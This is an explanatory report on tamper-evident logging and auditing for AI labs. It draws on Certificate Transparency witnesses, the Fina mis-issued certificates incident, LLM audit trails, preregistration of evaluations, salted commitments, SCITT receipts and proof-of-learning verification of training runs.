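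Their own design gives the job to a small group of witnesses. The operator sends each new tree head to all of them. Each witness replies with the most recent tree head it has stored, and the operator must prove that the new one extends it. If the proof is valid, the witness stores the new tree head and will sign it for anyone who asks. A user accepts a tree head once enough witnesses have signed it. Witnesses don't have to talk to each other or store any entries, and each tree head is only 112 bytes. In simulations with a 0.1-second delay on every message, enough witnesses accepted a new tree head within 0.3 to 3.1 seconds, depending on how many witnesses there were and how often they were offline.

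### How many witnesses would have to collude?

Suppose there are n witnesses and users insist on k signatures. To maintain two versions of the log, the operator needs k signatures on each, or 2k in total. If every witness signed only one version, there would be just n signatures. The other 2k − n have to come from witnesses who sign both versions, which an honest witness never does. The operator therefore needs at least 2k − n dishonest witnesses. With ten witnesses, the rule works out as follows:

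| Signatures required | Witnesses who must collude | Witnesses who can be missing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |

With ten witnesses, requiring five signatures doesn't protect against a split view, because the operator could show one version of the log to five honest witnesses and another version to the other five. Requiring all ten signatures prevents a split view as long as at least one witness is honest, but if any witness's server breaks, no one can accept new tree heads.

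To withstand f dishonest witnesses, 2k − n must be greater than f. Meiklejohn and colleagues discuss the standard choice of n = 3f + 1 and k = 2f + 1, for which

2k − n = 2(2f + 1) − (3f + 1) = f + 1

With f = 3, seven of the ten witnesses must sign. If three dishonest witnesses refuse, the other seven must all be online whenever a user asks, which Meiklejohn and colleagues don't consider realistic. They suggest assuming a smaller share of dishonest witnesses, so that honest ones can sometimes be offline.

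The calculation assumes that everyone uses the same list of witnesses and that the witnesses are independent. Independence is harder to achieve than it looks. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes 15 small devices, called ArmoredWitnesses, that custodians around the world keep running. Google's TrustFabric team operates the network, so the article counts all 15 as one "reputational unit". Requiring signatures from 10 of the 15 would protect against a few careless or corrupt custodians, but much less against a fault or a bad decision at TrustFabric.

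### Witness networks and log rules in 2025 and 2026

Witnessing is still at an early stage. In the spring of 2026, Google listed witnesses for development and staging (a rehearsal for real service) and was still preparing one for production. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* lists a testing witness and a staging witness from another log operator. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that its witness has "decent odds of encountering bugs". An earlier volunteer network, OmniWitness, mostly covered logs of software packages and firmware. A lab that wanted dependable witnesses for its own log would probably have to contract for them.

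Google tests Certificate Transparency logs itself rather than requiring witness signatures in Chrome's rules for website certificates. According to its log policy, it confirms that the logs are append-only and look the same from every point of view. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes automatic checks of availability, inclusion and consistency, and reports that security engineers aim to respond to problems within 24 hours. Much of the defence against split views therefore depends on Google, which also runs logs of its own.

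An operator cannot correct an entry in an append-only log, even when the error was an honest mistake. In September 2025, IPng Networks retired a log after a software bug put incorrect data into its Merkle tree in two places, and planned a new log to replace it.

Chrome changed its rules several times in this period. From April 2025 it accepted logs of the static-ct-api type, but each certificate still needed a timestamp from at least one log of the older type in case the new software failed. By November, three operators were running approved logs of the new type, and DeBlasio (2025) proposed dropping the older-log requirement in *Discussion*. The current policy does not include it.

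Google Chrome's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) made a more important change for completeness. Since 15 June 2026, authorities that Chrome trusts must log every precertificate before they issue the matching certificate. Previously, they could issue an unlogged certificate if the customer accepted that browsers would reject it. The policy still only recommends logging the finished certificates. DigiCert's *Logging public TLS/SSL certificates in to public CT logs* describes how one large authority responded. Since 1 June 2026, DigiCert has logged all its publicly trusted website certificates, including test certificates, and customers can no longer opt out.

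### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare runs a service at the address 1.1.1.1 that translates website names into numeric addresses for millions of devices. Many devices connect to it over an encrypted link and check that it has a valid certificate for 1.1.1.1. Someone who had a false certificate and could intercept a device's traffic might read its requests or send it to the wrong sites.

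Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. It revoked the first after 33 minutes and eight others over the following months, but three were still valid in September 2025. Fina told Cloudflare that the certificates were for internal testing and included 1.1.1.1 because of an error in entering the addresses.

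All twelve certificates were in public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only when other people pointed them out. Someone posted about them on the discussion site Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Cloudflare's bug-reporting programme received reports on 2 and 3 September, but staff misjudged both. Later on 3 September, the team saw a report on a public mailing list and declared an incident about an hour later. That same day, Zhang (2025) described the three valid certificates in *Incident Report*, posted to a Mozilla mailing list. Microsoft, whose list of trusted authorities included Fina, moved to block the certificates that evening, and Fina revoked the last of them the next morning. Google, Apple and Mozilla did not include Fina in their lists, so their users were not at risk by default.

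Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice because it operates logs and runs a monitor that warns customers about unexpected certificates for their domains. But its alerts didn't cover certificates issued for IP addresses. Its filtering was also too weak for a company with so many certificates, and staff could not review them all by hand. The alerts were so noisy that Cloudflare had not turned them on for all its own domains.

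The certificates were in the logs partly by luck. Most programs that look up addresses don't require logging, so Fina could have left the certificates out and they would still have worked for devices that trusted Fina. Cloudflare calls the detection "a lucky one". In *Financijska agencija (Fina): Mis-issued certificates*, Perincic answered a question on Mozilla's bug tracker on Fina's behalf, writing that Fina logged almost all its website certificates, but that 33 valid ones of a type used in payment services were not in any log.

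Conventional auditing had also missed the problem. Fina's written policy had allowed test certificates since 2019, and internal and outside auditors reviewed the authority every year. According to Perincic, Fina's own staff checked samples of customers' certificates but mistakenly left out the test certificates. Once people started reading the log entries, they found more faults within about a day. One was a certificate for 2.2.2.2, an address belonging to Oracle, which brought Fina's own count to 13. Other certificates covered private network addresses or names containing spaces. Fina later hired a new auditor, who delivered a report in February 2026.

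Fina says that the private keys never left its control and that it destroyed them, but Cloudflare cannot verify this. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates, but says it probably couldn't detect an interception close to a user.

### Why a monitor has to read every entry

To investigate the Fina certificates, Cloudflare's staff used crt.sh, a public website for searching the logs. The site is convenient, but its users can't tell from the search results whether any certificates are missing. Suppose Cloudflare had searched for 1.1.1.1 and received eleven certificates, each with a valid inclusion proof. Its staff could have used the proofs to confirm that those eleven were in the log, but not to detect that the twelfth was missing from the results.

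A log adds certificates in the order they arrive, so one for 1.1.1.1 could be anywhere in the tree, and the only way to prove that there are no others is to show every entry. Hicks (2023) points out in *SoK*, a survey of logging systems, that these proofs grow in direct proportion to the size of the log. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* therefore tells anyone checking a log's contents to download and inspect every entry at least once, even if only a few concern them. Anyone who relies on a search service instead has to trust whoever runs it.

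A different structure, the verifiable map, can prove that a search is complete. It is a Merkle tree with a slot for every possible name, determined by the name's hash. Nearly all of the 2^256 slots are empty, and the software doesn't need to store the empty ones. Because a name can be in only one slot, a short proof can show what that slot contains, or that it contains nothing. But new entries land all over the tree, which makes it hard to prove that nobody has removed an old one. Meiklejohn and colleagues combine maps and logs in a design called Mog. Each slot commits to a small append-only log for one name, and another log records every successive root of the map. The owner of a name can then check its full history without downloading everybody else's. To check that a map built from an existing log leaves nothing out, though, somebody still has to read the whole log.

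### How an AI lab differs from the web

An AI lab could adopt the same tree, proofs and most of the same roles. The biggest practical difference is that a lab has more to keep secret. A website shows its certificate to every visitor, so publishing it reveals little, but competitors could learn what a lab is working on from a list of its training runs. Witnesses need only tree heads and consistency proofs, not the entries, so a lab could use outside witnesses, even competitors, and reveal little more than how fast its log was growing. Monitors need the entries, so the lab would have to choose a few monitors and bind them to confidentiality. Hicks distinguishes between removing sensitive details before an entry goes into the log and removing them only when someone asks to see it. For an AI lab, removing them on request seems safer, because an auditor with higher clearance could still inspect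 the original.

A log with few readers is easier to check in some ways. An auditor and a regulator can expose a split view by emailing each other their tree heads once a week. They can also read every entry if the log covers only a lab's main decisions, perhaps a thousand a day. But a confidential log has no strangers reading it, and strangers found the Fina certificates after Cloudflare's own monitoring had failed. If the one permitted auditor filters out the wrong entries, as Cloudflare did, nobody else is likely to notice.

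Readers also need a way to recognise a bad entry. On the web, each domain owner knows which certificates it ordered. With some other logs, anyone can run the check. For example, any reader of the Go programming language's public log of software packages can confirm that no version of a package appears with two different hashes. A lab's log would allow a few checks like this, such as whether each deployment follows an approval for the same model hash. But an auditor who reads that a run was a small experiment doesn't have the kind of knowledge a domain owner has, and would need evidence from outside the log to dispute the entry.

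When readers of Certificate Transparency logs spot a problem, browser makers can stop trusting the certificate authority responsible, and certificate authorities know this. Hicks cites research on English local government, where requirements to publish data replaced formal audits and accountability weakened. An AI lab's log would need a regulator, a customer or a board with a similar power to impose consequences.

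An AI lab would also need a reason to make entries in such a log. Software that refuses to run unlogged releases could provide one for models released outside the lab. But nothing checks that a training run was logged the way a browser checks a certificate, so a model works just as well if the lab leaves its training run out of the log.

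## What should an AI lab record, and when?

Hash chains and Merkle trees protect useless entries as well as useful ones, so somebody has to decide which events a lab must log and what each entry must contain. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a list for large language models (LLMs). The resulting record, which the paper calls an LLM audit trail, combines technical events, such as the start of a training run, with the human decisions that allowed them.

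The paper's two example cases are a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage and a health system whose note-writing assistant may have left out follow-up care. In both, investigators need to know which version was live and who had approved it, but that information is scattered across configuration files and email threads. The design is therefore meant for companies that adapt and use models as well as for the labs that train them.

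### Capture, store and use

The audit trail has three layers. In the capture layer, small pieces of software called emitters sit inside the lab's training, release and serving tools and produce an entry whenever something notable happens. Ojewale and colleagues name these event types, among others:

| Stage | Event types |
|---|---|
| Training and testing | FineTuneStart, CheckpointSaved, Evaluation |
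| Release | DeploymentStarted, DeploymentCompleted, ServingConfigChanged |
| Operation | InferenceRequestMetadata, GuardrailTriggered, IncidentOpened |
| Human decisions | Approval, RiskWaiver, Attestation |

The edit to Grok's prompt in May 2025 would have been a ServingConfigChanged event.

People write the entries in the last row. An Approval authorises something, such as the use of a dataset or the release of a model. A RiskWaiver permits a departure from a normal control for a limited time or purpose. An Attestation is a formal statement, for example that an evaluation was complete. Each entry records the person responsible, the reason, the models it applies to, any limits, and supporting documents. Ojewale and colleagues argue that engineering tools already record the technical side in detail but often omit who approved a change and why. Waivers seem especially useful to an auditor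 because they show who allowed the lab to skip a test and why.

The store layer links the entries in a hash chain and keeps them in an append-only file or database. Signatures, write-once storage and an outside timestamping service are optional. In the use layer, auditors replay the chain to check it, filter the entries to rebuild the history of one model, and export those they need. The lab can also log each export to record who looked at which entries.

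Every entry has the same core fields, which give its identifier and time, the system and person (or program) that produced it, the event type, and the model, dataset and deployment concerned. It also has a free-form field for details, the previous entry's hash, its own hash, and an optional signature. Regulators or industries can add "profiles" with stricter rules. In Ojewale and colleagues' example, an Approval must exist before any DeploymentCompleted event.

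The free-form field leaves a lot open, and *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) suggests more specific contents. The record for a training dataset contains the root of a Merkle tree over all the documents. The record for a set of weights contains their hash and identifies the training run that produced them. The record for a deployment contains the hash of the weights in use. Each record includes the hash of the one before, so a reader can trace a deployed model back to its data. The paper is an individual's draft with an expiry date of 2 October 2026, so it has no official standing. Some of its sample fields, such as one stating that all the data was licensed, are only the lab's assertions.

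### What the open-source library does

Ojewale and colleagues also wrote a small Python library, llm-audit-trail, to show that the idea is practical. Once an engineer adds one line to a training script that uses Hugging Face tools, the library logs the start and end of fine-tuning, each checkpoint and each evaluation. Other parts register datasets, log requests to a running model, and let managers enter approvals, waivers and attestations from a command line. All entries go into one text file, and a function called verify_log replays the hash chain and reports the first mismatch.

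The library covers only part of the design. Its entries have hashes but no signatures, so anyone who can write to the file can enter an approval under someone else's name. It doesn't encrypt anything. An auditor can filter the file for approvals and deployments, but has to apply the approval rule separately. The library logs only the training scripts that someone has attached it to, and a lab with its own training software would have to write its own emitters.

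A log in the library's own file format still passes verify_log after someone deletes the last lines, or edits an entry and recomputes the later hashes. Any hash chain checked on its own has the same weakness. This contradicts Ojewale and colleagues, who write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the trail. The optional outside timestamps would expose both kinds of tampering, provided the auditor compares them with the file.

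The same gap affects tests of AuditWeave, a similar Python library. In 2,000 randomised trials, 500 each of editing, reordering, deleting and inserting events, AuditWeave detected every change (Nakrani, 2026). But unless the software keeps a separate count of events, deleting only the last event would leave a valid chain, so the 500 deletion trials presumably all removed earlier events. Nakrani acknowledges that someone who controls the storage could recompute the whole chain, and leaves outside anchoring to future work.

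### A worked log for one model

Suppose a lab develops a model called Heron and logs ten events in March. The four-character codes stand for the full hashes of the weights.

| No. | Time | Event | Weights | Details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 March, 09:00 | Approval | | Head of research allows training run R7 |
| 2 | 2 March, 10:00 | FineTuneStart | | R7 starts |
| 3 | 9 March, 18:00 | CheckpointSaved | 7c1e | Output of R7 |
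| 4 | 10 March, 09:00 | EvaluationPlanned | 7c1e | Cyberattack test, one attempt, passes if score is below 20% |
| 5 | 11 March, 16:00 | Evaluation | 7c1e | Score 14%, for the plan in entry 4 |
| 6 | 12 March, 11:00 | Approval | 7c1e | Safety committee allows trial with 1,000 users |
| 7 | 12 March, 15:00 | DeploymentCompleted | 7c1e | Trial with 1,000 users |
| 8 | 20 March, 10:00 | CheckpointSaved | e093 | Output of R8 |
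| 9 | 21 March, 02:00 | DeploymentCompleted | e093 | All users |
| 10 | 21 March, 14:00 | Approval | e093 | Safety committee allows release to all users |

(EvaluationPlanned is an addition to Ojewale and colleagues' event types.) A program can apply the approval rule like this:

```
for each DeploymentCompleted entry d:
    look for an Approval entry a where
        a comes before d in the log
        a and d have the same weights hash
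        a allows at least as many users as d reached
    if there is none, report d
```

Entry 7 passes because of entry 6. The program reports entry 9, because the only approval for e093 comes twelve hours later.

A program that compared only model names would accept entry 6 as the approval for entry 9, since both checkpoints are versions of Heron. The rule uses the order of the entries rather than their timestamps, so changing the time on entry 10 to 20 March before logging it wouldn't change the result. The program can compare the numbers of users only if the committee enters them in a standard format rather than a paragraph of text.

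The same ten entries show two more problems. Checkpoint e093 came from run R8, but the log has no approval or start for R8, and nobody evaluated e093 before release. If entry 5 were missing, a program would also detect a planned test with no result. A program can therefore find some gaps from the log alone, wherever one entry refers to another that should exist.

If the lab had left out entries 8 to 10, however, every check would have passed. The checks would also have missed the late approval if staff had waited until after 14:00 to log the deployment. A program can establish the order of the entries, but this matches the order of events only if people log each event promptly. It also can't verify from these entries that the test gave 14% or that the committee read the result.

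### Why some entries must come before the event

Entry 4 commits the lab to a test before anyone knows the score. Without such entries, a lab could run a test many times and log only the best result.

Public rankings have had a similar problem. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies could test several private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a well-known chatbot ranking, and withdraw the scores they disliked. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. This selection biased the published scores upwards, even if the site calculated each one correctly.

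In a test for dangerous abilities, the lab would usually want a low score. Scores vary from one attempt to the next, partly because models choose their words with some randomness. Suppose a model that ought to fail has a 20% chance of passing any single attempt by luck. If the lab tries ten times, the chance of at least one pass is

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

A lab that logs tests only after running them can make ten attempts, record only the one that passed by luck, and still have a log that satisfies every integrity check. If the lab has to log a plan before each attempt, an auditor will see ten plans and ask about the nine missing results.

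A plan has to cover anything the lab might be tempted to change later. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), which sets out a protocol for testing AI research agents, requires testers to register the task, model, tools, budgets, baseline, stopping rule and statistical analysis before the run. It also sets a fixed error budget, and every attempt that starts uses up part of it, even if it never finishes. Otherwise a lab could abandon attempts that were going badly and report them as hardware failures. For example, testers who accept a 5% risk of a false success could divide it among five attempts at 1% each, and an attempt that crashed would still use up its 1%.

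Similar rules are appearing in safety testing. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends registering the types of harm, the sampling method and the decision criteria before anyone decides whether to deploy. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, asks developers to state what results would have changed their conclusion and, for full credit, whether they registered those criteria in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, offers a protocol for registering and reporting AI evaluations in general.

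A tool called PRML produces evidence that the registration came first. The tester puts nine fields describing the evaluation into a file and hashes it, and an independent authority timestamps the hash, according to its author's funding page on Manifund. According to PRML's page on PyPI, a site for sharing Python software, this doesn't prove that the result is true.

Advance registration has a loophole. A lab could run the test privately ten times, adjust the model until it passed, and then log a plan for a test whose result it already knew. The log can't rule out these unlogged rehearsals. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes an exam for AI models that combines secret questions, standard testing software and a rule that developers must freeze their model before the exam, because each of these leaves a gap by itself. An auditor could apply the same idea to a lab's log:

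1. The lab logs the hash of the checkpoint and the test plan.
2. The auditor confirms that the entry has arrived, then releases new questions.
3. The lab runs the test and logs the result, whatever it is.

The lab can still practise on similar questions, but it can't know its score on these ones.

A lab also needs to log each training run when it starts. If it logged only finished runs, it could leave out any that had produced something alarming. An auditor can ask about a FineTuneStart entry that has no matching end entry, and a regulator could learn of a large run while it was still going on.

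An auditor needs outside evidence of when the lab wrote an entry to confirm that it was written before a test. Suppose the lab sends its latest hash to an auditor every midnight, logs a plan at 9:00 and runs the test at 10:00. The next midnight hash covers both the plan and the result, so the auditor can't rule out that the lab wrote the plan after seeing the score. The lab needs to send the auditor a hash as soon as it logs a plan, then wait for a reply before starting the test.

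### When does an entry count as saved?

When a program writes to a file, the operating system usually keeps the data in memory for a while before writing it to disk. If the power fails during that time, the log entry is lost. A logging system that reports an entry as saved too early could therefore let a deployment go ahead and then lose the only record of it.

*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a prototype, RuntimeGuard-AI V2, that checks each request to an AI system against a policy, logs the decision and returns a signed receipt. The receipt contains the log entry's sequence number, a hash of the request, and a marker showing whether the entry had reached the disk. In "buffered" mode, the prototype returns the receipt immediately, with the entry marked as not durable. In the other two modes, it returns the receipt only after the operating system has forced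 the entry onto the disk.

Beshane measured the cost of waiting on an Apple M4 Pro computer, with four threads (parallel streams of work) and requests of 2,048 bytes:

| Mode | Median time per request | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Policy check only, no entry | 0.0009 ms | 1.7 million |
| Buffered entry with receipt | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
| Entry's data forced to disk | 16.0 ms | 240 |
| Data and file information forced to disk | 16.0 ms | 244 |

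Forcing each entry to disk made the system about 112 times slower than buffering. More threads didn't help, because the prototype writes entries one at a time to keep them in order. With eight threads, the rate stayed at about 243 entries a second and the median wait rose to 32 ms.

Even so, 240 entries a second is about 20 million a day. A lab could easily wait for each entry to be written to disk when it logs approvals, training runs and releases. The delay matters more if the lab wants a separate entry for each message to a popular chatbot.

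Hashing itself takes much less time. Nakrani found that AuditWeave took 22 microseconds (millionths of a second) to record an event, compared with 0.24 microseconds to add the same information to an ordinary Python list. That is 93 times slower but allows about 44,600 events a second on one processor core. Checking a chain of 100,000 events took 1.21 seconds. Since the comparison was with a list in memory, the 22 microseconds probably don't include any wait for a disk.

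If a write fails, Beshane's prototype stops accepting new requests, since carrying on could leave a gap in the numbering. When it restarts, it discards an incomplete last entry but will not open a log that has a damaged entry or a missing number. A lab that copied this behaviour would have to decide what happens to its products while the log is down. Stopping a release until the log recovers seems reasonable, but stopping a training run on thousands of chips would be expensive, so a lab might let that run continue and queue its entries.

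An entry saved on the lab's own disk should survive a power cut, but the lab can still alter or delete it. Beshane does not cover attacks in which an administrator replaces the software, keys and logs together, or attacks that restore the whole directory from an older copy. An auditor who distrusts the lab should count an entry as saved only once someone outside the lab holds a hash that covers it. The receipts help because anyone who keeps one can later demand the matching entry.

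### Checking entries that the lab keeps secret

A lab can log a salted commitment in place of a confidential entry. It generates a long random number, the salt, and calculates

commitment = HASH(salt || entry)

The lab records the commitment in the log and keeps the entry and salt in its private storage. To open the commitment, the lab gives the entry and salt to an auditor, who repeats the calculation.

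The salt matters most for short, guessable fields, such as a percentage score with one decimal place, which has only 1,001 possible values. A later revision of the Sentinel Protocol, an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), replaced plain hashes with salted commitments.

The lab can also commit to each field separately, with a different salt for each. For entry 5 in the Heron log, it could then show an outside evaluator the hash of the weights and the name of the test but not the score, or show a regulator the score but not how the test works.

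Encryption can similarly let a lab reveal some whole entries and keep others secret. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a log for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software tools. The log holds only fixed-size records with hashes and basic facts such as the time and the tool, and the encrypted contents are stored elsewhere. Each batch of events has a key derived from one master key, and each event has a key derived from its batch key. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand gets three keys, which cannot decrypt the rest. An auditor who obtains a batch key, for example through a court order, can read every event in that batch. The hash is computed from the unencrypted contents, so contents short enough to guess would still need a salt.

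Auditors should choose which entries to open, since a lab that chose for them could avoid the faulty ones. Because the entries are numbered, an auditor can ask for them by position without knowing what they contain, and would notice if the lab refused to open one. If ten of a log's 200 secret entries are faulty, an auditor who opens 40 at random has about a 90% chance of finding at least one faulty entry.

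Even entries with secret contents reveal some information. Kao (2026) points out in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* that a record's length can reveal what kind of event it describes, and proposes making all records the same size. The timing of entries is harder to hide, and competitors who saw a burst of CheckpointSaved events might guess that a new model was nearly ready.

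### Signed statements and receipts

A lab can use an existing format to send commitments to an outsider. The IETF has a general design called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), which Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues specify in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*. They describe it as a generalisation of Certificate Transparency, with signed statements about any product in place of certificates.

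For a lab, the process would work as follows:

1. The lab, as the issuer, signs a statement such as "the safety committee approved weights 7c1e for a trial". If the text is confidential, the lab signs a statement containing only its hash (which should be salted).
2. It sends the statement to a transparency service, ideally one that another organisation runs.
3. The service checks the signature and its own published rules for accepting statements, then adds the statement to an append-only log.
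4. The service returns a receipt, which is a signed proof that the statement is in the log.

The service must add the statement to its log before it releases the receipt, unlike a Certificate Transparency log, which can return a promise to add an entry before adding it. A lab that waits for the receipt before starting a test therefore has outside evidence that the plan came before the test. Anyone who trusts the service's key can check the receipt without contacting the service. A lab can also register the same statement with several services.

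A log service should accept deployment statements that lack an earlier approval and let auditors find the problem. If the service refused such a statement, the lab might deploy the model anyway, and the log would then contain no evidence of the violation.

Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that issuers can still make false statements or register only some of their statements, and that the order in the log may differ from the order of signing. They advise users to reject statements that come without a receipt, as browsers do with unlogged certificates. They also allow a service whose signing key has been stolen to roll its log back to a point before the theft. A rollback could remove genuine entries too, so auditors should keep their own copies of receipts.

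The SCITT architecture became a Proposed Standard, the first level of formal IETF standard, in June 2026, according to the working group's list of documents, IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*. Slides from an IETF (2026) meeting show that the receipt format followed on 30 June. In late November the standard way for software to communicate with a transparency service was still with the editors. Microsoft already documents a service built on the design.

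The same list includes 39 related documents, many about recording what AI agents do. One defines a SCITT format for PRML's evaluation plans, and another covers completeness and sampling in logs that hold only hashes. Nearly all are individual proposals, which anyone may submit, so a lab that adopted one today might have to change its format later.

### Personal data and deletion

An audit log can easily accumulate personal data. It includes the names of employees who approve releases, and entries about a running model may contain what users typed. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it. It also lets people demand deletion in many situations, with exceptions such as records that another law requires. An append-only log seems to make deletion impossible.

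In some designs, erasing personal data makes verification fail. Each hash in Ojewale and colleagues' library covers the full text of the entry, so erasing one user's name would make verify_log report a mismatch. An auditor couldn't tell from the hashes whether the lab had obeyed a privacy request or destroyed evidence. They advise keeping personal content to a minimum, and their library stores hashes of users' requests instead of the full text, though those hashes also need salts.

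The usual solution is to keep personal data out of the log from the start. The log holds a salted commitment, and the lab stores the file and the salt somewhere it can erase them. When it deletes the file, the hash chain or Merkle tree stays intact. How much anyone can prove afterwards depends on what the lab kept:

| What the lab keeps | What it can still prove |
|---|---|
| File, salt and commitment | Exactly what the file contained when the lab logged it |
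| Salt and commitment | Whether a copy that someone else produces is genuine |
| Commitment only | That a commitment was in the log, in that position, by a certain date |

Keeping the salt makes it possible to verify a copy of a deleted file, such as a safety report that a former employee later produces. But anyone who has the salt can also test guesses about the file's contents, so for a short item such as a name, deleting only the file may not count as deletion. Under the GDPR, information is still personal if someone could reasonably use additional information to link it to a person. Deleting the salt as well is safer for privacy, but then even a genuine copy can't be verified. Deletion must also cover backups and any copies auditors hold.

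Employees' names are harder to remove, because accountability depends on them. A lab could log staff numbers instead and store the list that matches numbers to names separately, keeping it for longer than it keeps chat messages.

A lab could also use privacy as an excuse to destroy inconvenient files. To discourage this, it should log each deletion, with the entries affected, the reason and the person who authorised it. An auditor could then check whether deletions cluster around failed tests or investigations. Basic facts such as an event's type, its date and the hash of the weights usually aren't personal data, so they can stay readable in the log. After a deletion, an auditor could still confirm that the safety committee logged an approval for Heron's weights 7c1e before the trial.

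Labs may delete a model's weights or test transcripts simply to save space. The log would still hold the score of 14%, but nobody could repeat the test without the weights or reread the model's answers without the transcripts. A lab should therefore keep both at least until an auditor has examined them.

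## How can a log entry be checked against the computation it describes?

According to the Heron log, training run R7 produced the weights 7c1e, which scored 14% on a cyberattack test. Suppose R7 also included undeclared hacking exercises, and the real score was 34%. The training and test entries would both be false, but the lab logged them on time, so every inclusion and consistency proof would still succeed. To discover the lie, an auditor would have to compare the entries with the computation.

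The auditor could repeat part of the computation, rely on a chip's signed statement about the software it ran, or ask the lab for a mathematical proof. These methods differ in the resources they require and in whom the auditor has to trust.

### Repeating part of a training run

Training is a long series of steps. In each step, software takes a batch of examples and adjusts the weights so that the model does slightly better on them. An auditor with the same starting weights, batches and settings can repeat a stretch of training and check whether the resulting weights match the lab's. Repeating a whole run would take as much computation as the original, so in practice an auditor can only check a sample.

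Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a way to do this. The trainer saves the weights every k steps and records which examples went into each batch, hashes of those examples, and the training settings. The verifier then works through the record:

1. Check the starting weights. A new model starts from random numbers, so a statistical test can show whether they fit the random distribution the trainer claims. If the run started from an existing model, that model needs a proof of its own.
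2. For each pass through the data, find the Q stretches in which the weights moved furthest.
3. Load the checkpoint at the start of each of these stretches, repeat the k steps, and compare the result with the trainer's next checkpoint.
4. Accept the record if every difference is below a threshold, δ.

Jia and colleagues chose to check the largest weight changes between checkpoints because honest training tends to move in small steps, so a forger's shortcuts should show up as larger ones. If a pass through the data takes S steps, and the verifier makes Q checks per pass that each repeat the k steps between two checkpoints, it repeats Qk/S of the run. With 10,000 steps per pass, checkpoints every 100 steps and five checks per pass, that is 5%. Storage can be a bigger burden. One copy of the weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B takes about 810 gigabytes, according to Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and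 Wang in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. A thousand checkpoints of that size would fill 810 terabytes.

The verifier needs a threshold because rerunning an honestly reported computation seldom reproduces its results exactly. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The chips used for training add thousands of numbers in parallel in an order that varies. *Hawkeye* (2026) points out that even the same hardware can give different results when it schedules the work differently.

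This makes the hashes in the log less useful than they look. Even if an auditor repeats the end of R7 correctly, rounding differences will almost certainly give the resulting file a different hash from 7c1e. The auditor needs the weights themselves to measure how much the two results differ.

### Forged training records

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a record would cost at least as much as training the model. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, which shares several authors with the original paper, showed that this was wrong. They produced forgeries that passed the check under a range of settings, for a fraction of what earlier attacks cost. (One of those earlier attacks had worked only when the forger could choose the spacing of the checkpoints, which is the verifier's job.)

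A forger can exploit both of the verifier's concessions. They can hide false steps within the tolerance for rounding noise. If the rule for choosing which stretches of training to check is predictable, they can also steer the verifier towards harmless ones. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can build a provably secure version without a better theory of how training behaves. For example, nobody knows whether only one training path could have produced a given set of final weights.

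*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) observes that if two convincing training records contain different data but end in the same weights, the model appears both to have and not to have trained on some examples. A lab could then show the auditor a record of R7 that omits the hacking exercises.

A log makes these attacks harder, because the forgers start from the finished weights and invent a training history for them. If the lab has to log the hash of each checkpoint during training, and an outsider holds the log's latest hash, the lab must commit to the early checkpoints before it has the final ones. Fang and colleagues also consider commitments a promising direction. But a lab could first train the real model in secret, then log an invented run at a believable pace.

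### Proof-of-training-data

Proof-of-learning was meant partly to settle who owns a model, so its designers were guarding against a thief trying to avoid the cost of training. A lab that wants to hide some of its data has already paid for training and may be willing to spend more on a good forgery. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) therefore set a stricter goal, called proof-of-training-data, which is a record that no forger with a feasible amount of computing power could fake. They don't claim to have reached this goal, and describe their methods as an opening proposal.

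Their first defence takes away the lab's freedom to choose its random numbers. The lab must calculate a seed from the dataset:

seed = H(H(d₁) || H(d₂) || … || H(dₐ) || r)

Here d₁ to dₐ are the training examples and r is a short random number that lets the lab try several seeds. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. If the lab changes one character in one example, the order changes completely. The lab therefore can't craft examples to steer the weights toward values it wants, because it doesn't know what the weights will be when each example is used.

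The other defence uses a quirk of training. A model does unusually well on examples it has just seen, and the effect fades as training continues. Choi and colleagues measure it as

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen examples − loss on d

where W is a checkpoint and loss is a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. If the lab really trained on example d during a certain stretch, M should jump at the next checkpoint. The verifier can test 1% of the examples in every stretch without doing any training. Together with checking the seed, this costs about 1.3% of the original run.

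Choi and colleagues tried this on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and on public models of up to a billion parameters. The tests exposed a record that joined two separate runs, because the later checkpoints showed no sign of having memorized the earlier data. They also exposed invented checkpoints and false claims to have trained on data that was left out of training.

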